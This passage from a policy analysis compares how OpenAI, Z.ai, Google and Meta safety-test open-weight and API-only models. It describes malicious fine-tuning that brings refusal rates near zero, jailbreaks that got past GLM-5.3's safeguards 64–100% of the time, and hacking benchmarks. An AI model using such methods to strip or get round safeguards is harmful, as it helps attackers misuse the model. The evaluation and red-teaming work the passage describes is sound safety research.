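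Results from API tests are also hard to interpret because they measure the model and its filters together. Suppose two models have had equally good safety training and each refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests. One developer also runs a filter that catches 24 of the 30 requests its model would have answered, so its service blocks 94 requests while the other's blocks 70. The first developer deserves credit for the filter, but someone who saw only these totals might wrongly conclude that the second developer had trained its model less carefully.

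Testers would need to run each model with and without its developer's filters to separate the model's own behavior from the effect of the filters. For a closed model, this requires the developer's help.

Refusal tests may also miss the most durable safeguard an open-weight developer can use, which is to leave dangerous biology documents out of the training data. A model trained this way might readily answer a question about a pathogen but get it wrong. Its developer would look careless in a test that counted refusals, even though this safeguard is much harder to remove than trained refusals. Testers can check for this by marking the answers for accuracy. This defence is weak for GLM-5.2, because SaferAI found it only a few months behind the leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks.

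## What the same developer does under each kind of release

Comparing the OpenAI models whose weights are published with those it only sells access to avoids many of the problems of comparing Anthropic with DeepSeek. OpenAI has the same managers, lawyers and reputation in both cases, so these can't explain why it tested one model differently from another.

But the models may still differ, because a company chooses which ones to open. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High. If OpenAI had tested gpt-oss less, it might have done so because the model was weaker.

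Safety work on one model can also benefit another. Suppose a data filter takes ten person-months to build and one to apply. A company that has already built it for its paid models needs only one more person-month to protect an open model, whereas a company that sells no models needs 11. Companies like OpenAI and Google could also lose many paying customers in a scandal. They may therefore take more care over their open models than developers that only publish weights.

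### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company would postpone the open-weight model it had planned to release the following week. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests, and pointed out that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late. We would expect such a delay if irreversibility makes developers more careful.

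*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning tests, called "malicious fine-tuning" in the paper. The OpenAI team wanted to know what a determined attacker could do after retraining the model, whereas other open-weight developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests.

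The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and at least $1 million worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It then acted as that attacker, training a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's best methods.

The team first used an extra round of training to bring the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI therefore had to assume, when judging the release, that refusals would give no protection against a serious attacker.

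For biology, the team trained the model further on specialised questions and on searching the web. It then gave the model four tests of knowledge that might help someone create a biological threat. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team compared the results with those of a version of o3 without the usual refusals. OpenAI had released o3 only through its API and had judged it to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three.

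SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. The claim that gpt-oss remained below o3 therefore depends on OpenAI's own tests, though matching o3 would still have put it below High.

Retraining made much less difference to the model's hacking ability. The team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the model must break into a practice system to find hidden text. On a separate set of professional-level puzzles, the retrained model scored below o3 and slightly above the original, a gain within the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or misusing tools, which training on hacking did little to correct.

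Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker using a private computer to search public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably couldn't.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections, a safeguard that might outlast retraining. The halving seems to have had little effect. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an API-only model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This doesn't conflict with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues removed the dangerous documents altogether, which is a much stronger measure than halving a collection.

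These tests left out a model's ability to improve AI systems, which OpenAI's framework also covers, because the team thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area. The training sets were small, the model had only basic tools, and nobody tried putting the filtered documents back. A better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

### What METR was allowed to review

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It read an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR's own table lists eight as adopted and one more as partly addressed.

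| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out more of the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Run additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reduce the danger | 1 | 0 |
| Provide other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI adopted most of the suggestions for training and using the model more effectively in the tests, but only a third of those for additional tests. It had asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, so METR could not propose a long study. METR also did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

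In one case, the review led OpenAI to change how it tested gpt-oss. OpenAI's o3 had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, in which a model must find errors in laboratory procedures, so METR thought this test might determine whether a model counted as High. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI rechecked the test and trained gpt-oss on similar material. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated the models' performance. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse than the experts on the test.

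METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would rate a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set these thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. A model that scores 58 on a test would be rated High if the threshold were 55 but not if it were 60. Outsiders who know only the score have to trust that the company set the threshold before it saw the result and kept to it.

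METR was not fully independent either. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the final one. It says its conclusions stayed the same.

OpenAI placed similar conditions on METR's report about GPT-5, an API-only model released two days after gpt-oss. So for both kinds of release, OpenAI used the same outside reviewer and kept control over what the reviewer published.

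### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI judged gpt-oss by both its absolute risk, meaning whether the model exceeded a fixed level of danger, and its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it added beyond existing models. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release. That reason seems weak, since being unable to correct a mistake could equally justify a stricter absolute limit.

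Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. After retraining, gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on some tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. Before retraining and without web access, on most tests at least one of the other models scored close to it. The team concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available.

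OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other three models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals. Suppose retraining raises gpt-oss's score from 60 to 70, and a rival scores 65 without retraining. gpt-oss appears to lead by 5 points, but if retraining would also have raised the rival's score by 10 points, gpt-oss is really 5 points behind. The unequal comparison therefore strengthens OpenAI's claim that its model added little. It doesn't address the separate worry that OpenAI failed to draw out everything gpt-oss could do.

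A bigger problem, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that many small increases in risk can add up. Suppose experts agree that a score of 100 is dangerous, the best open model scores 70, and each developer considers an increase of 5 acceptable. After six releases, anyone can download a model that scores 100, although no developer thought its own increase was large. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should consider absolute risk as well.

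A marginal test also means that the least careful developer can lower the standard for all the others. If one company publishes an untested model that would score 90, every other company can publish a model that scores 90 and say that it adds no risk. They may be right, since withholding their own models would no longer protect anyone.

Counting only the harm a release adds could reduce safety effort even if the developer bore the same share of that harm. In the small model of incentives, an open-weight developer that bears a quarter of the harm and has lasting safeguards chooses an effort of 0.25 when it counts all 100 units of harm. If it counts only the 10 units its release adds, it chooses 0.025. Critics might mistake the low effort for moral hazard, when the developer is responding to what others have already released.

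For gpt-oss, at least, OpenAI did more than test for marginal risk. It retrained the model as an attacker might, which few other open-weight developers have reported doing, and found that the retrained model stayed below the company's absolute limit. This is good evidence that publishing weights can lead a developer to do more testing before release.

OpenAI does different safety work for its strongest API-only models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the company's best score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. To prepare for models with High hacking ability, OpenAI planned access controls, monitoring, tools that block or redirect unsafe activity, test attacks by outside specialists and a programme for trusted users. Its documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, an API-only model that it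 treated as High in computer security, also describes what OpenAI calls a "layered safety stack".

Many of those layers run on OpenAI's own servers, so it couldn't have shipped them with gpt-oss. They also need staff for as long as the model is in use. OpenAI may therefore do more safety work overall on an API-only model, even if it runs an additional kind of test before publishing weights. We can't compare the totals because OpenAI's accounts of these tests and safeguards don't include the staff time or money spent on each.

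### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights without any hacking results, but it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights two months later. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold them back for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists prices for Z.ai's subscriptions and API, so customers could apparently also use the model while its weights were held back.

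Z.ai planned an open release for both models, so the method of release can't explain the change. The increase in ability is a more likely reason. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them, which the company had not intended. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's documentation, the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 130 within six hours each, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

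According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said Z.ai was, to their knowledge, the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher took this as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights better. Concordia had worked with Z.ai on recommendations for open-weight models, so the researcher was not a complete outsider.

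Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, so the other measures mainly protected Z.ai's hosted service. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have not set an end date for that requirement.

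The two weeks could still have been useful if the testers had found a serious problem, but a short trial with few testers will mostly reveal common faults. Suppose each tester has a one in 500 chance of finding a particular fault on any given day. Twenty testers working for 14 days would have a 43% chance of finding it. If 10,000 people then downloaded the model and each had the same daily chance, at least one would almost certainly find it on the first day.

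Z.ai's documentation gives scores on 16 tests of ability, three of them about hacking, but no results for refusals or for modified copies of the model. Yet Z.ai, in recommendations it wrote with Concordia, calls an adversarial fine-tuning test necessary before open release. Z.ai may have run such a test privately or described it elsewhere.

GLM-5.3 shows why such a test matters. Z.ai made it by further training GLM-5.2's base model, so everyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had much of what they needed to make something similar, though they would still have needed Z.ai's training tasks and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's retraining barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, whereas Z.ai's more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. If a model is still poor at hacking after adversarial fine-tuning, it may therefore be only because the testers did not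 train it for long enough or on the right tasks.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026), concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards against misuse. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

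Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would gain if customers or governments came to distrust open weights. It had restricted access to its own Mythos Preview model because of similar hacking abilities. Nvidia has the opposite commercial interest, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports that many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as developers establish that it is safe.

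Other testers support Anthropic's account of the model's ability. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, about four months behind the leading American systems. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, its best recorded result for an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

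Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own model, Mythos Preview, on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic also made a version of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals that could still do most of its normal work.

The released model must have refused some requests, since Anthropic had refusals to weaken, but it refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular's testers tried. Z.ai therefore seems to have done some safety training, as it said, without making the model refuse tasks of that kind.

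Anthropic's comparison with Claude also reflects the filters that Anthropic runs on its own servers, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 as carefully as Anthropic trained Claude and still done worse. The report is better evidence of the risk that remains after release than of how much safety work Z.ai did.

Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects for more. Defenders still have to fix each flaw before an attacker uses it. Anthropic tried to give them a head start by limiting access to Mythos Preview, which helped its partners find more than 10,000 flaws, while Z.ai's partners had a head start of two weeks.

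OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss would probably have led to a different decision about GLM-5.3. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as High in hacking ability. If CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag is right, GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the leading American models of spring 2026, so it might well have exceeded OpenAI's absolute limit. It also added a lot to the hacking ability available in downloadable models, since it far outscored Kimi K3 on ExploitBench.

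| | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | August 2025 | June 2026 | About two weeks after the hosted launch in August 2026 |
| Developer's published tests for dangerous abilities | Biology and hacking | None on hacking | Hacking |
| Developer's tests of modified copies | Yes, after removing refusals and retraining | None reported | None in the model's documentation |
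| Threshold for withholding the weights | "High" level considered; exact scores undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Outside review before release | METR reviewed the method; SecureBio helped with tests | None reported | Selected security partners |
| Outside tests after release | Not covered here | CAISI and others | CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular |
| Delay for safety work | About three weeks | None reported | Two weeks |

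### Google's and Meta's models

Google's technical report on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models released in March 2025, accepts that irreversible releases need rigorous risk assessment. But it argues that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about a weaker one. Google therefore ran a shortened set of tests on Gemma 3. It still used multiple-choice questions to test the models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and judged that knowledge to be low.

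Google published more extensive tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an API-only model it previewed later the same month. The tests covered hacking, AI research and deception as well as weapons, and the model reached an early-warning level in hacking. So Google reported less testing for its open-weight model, Gemma, as the moral-hazard view predicts. But Gemini was much more capable, and Google gives this as its reason for testing Gemma less.

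Google's reasoning works well for Gemma as released, because if Gemini can't do a dangerous task, a weaker model probably can't either. It works less well for retrained copies. Suppose a score of 70 in some field is dangerous, Gemini scores 60 and Gemma scores 45. Both seem safe, but if someone can add 30 points to Gemma's score by training it only in that field, the copy will score 75. To rule this out, Google would have to retrain Gemma and test the result, and Casper and colleagues found no mention of such a test in the Gemma 3 report.

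Meta's move from Llama 4 to the API-only Muse Spark is weak evidence about the effect of the release method, because Meta's safety framework and legal duties changed over the same period. Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 could provide a much better comparison because they are successive versions of one model, and Meta kept the weights of 1.1 private but planned to publish those of 1.2. If Meta tested 1.2 less thoroughly than 1.1, it would be hard to attribute the difference to funding, country or a large gap in ability. If Meta repeated the earlier tests and also tested modified copies of 1.2, it would have done more testing because it planned to publish the weights.
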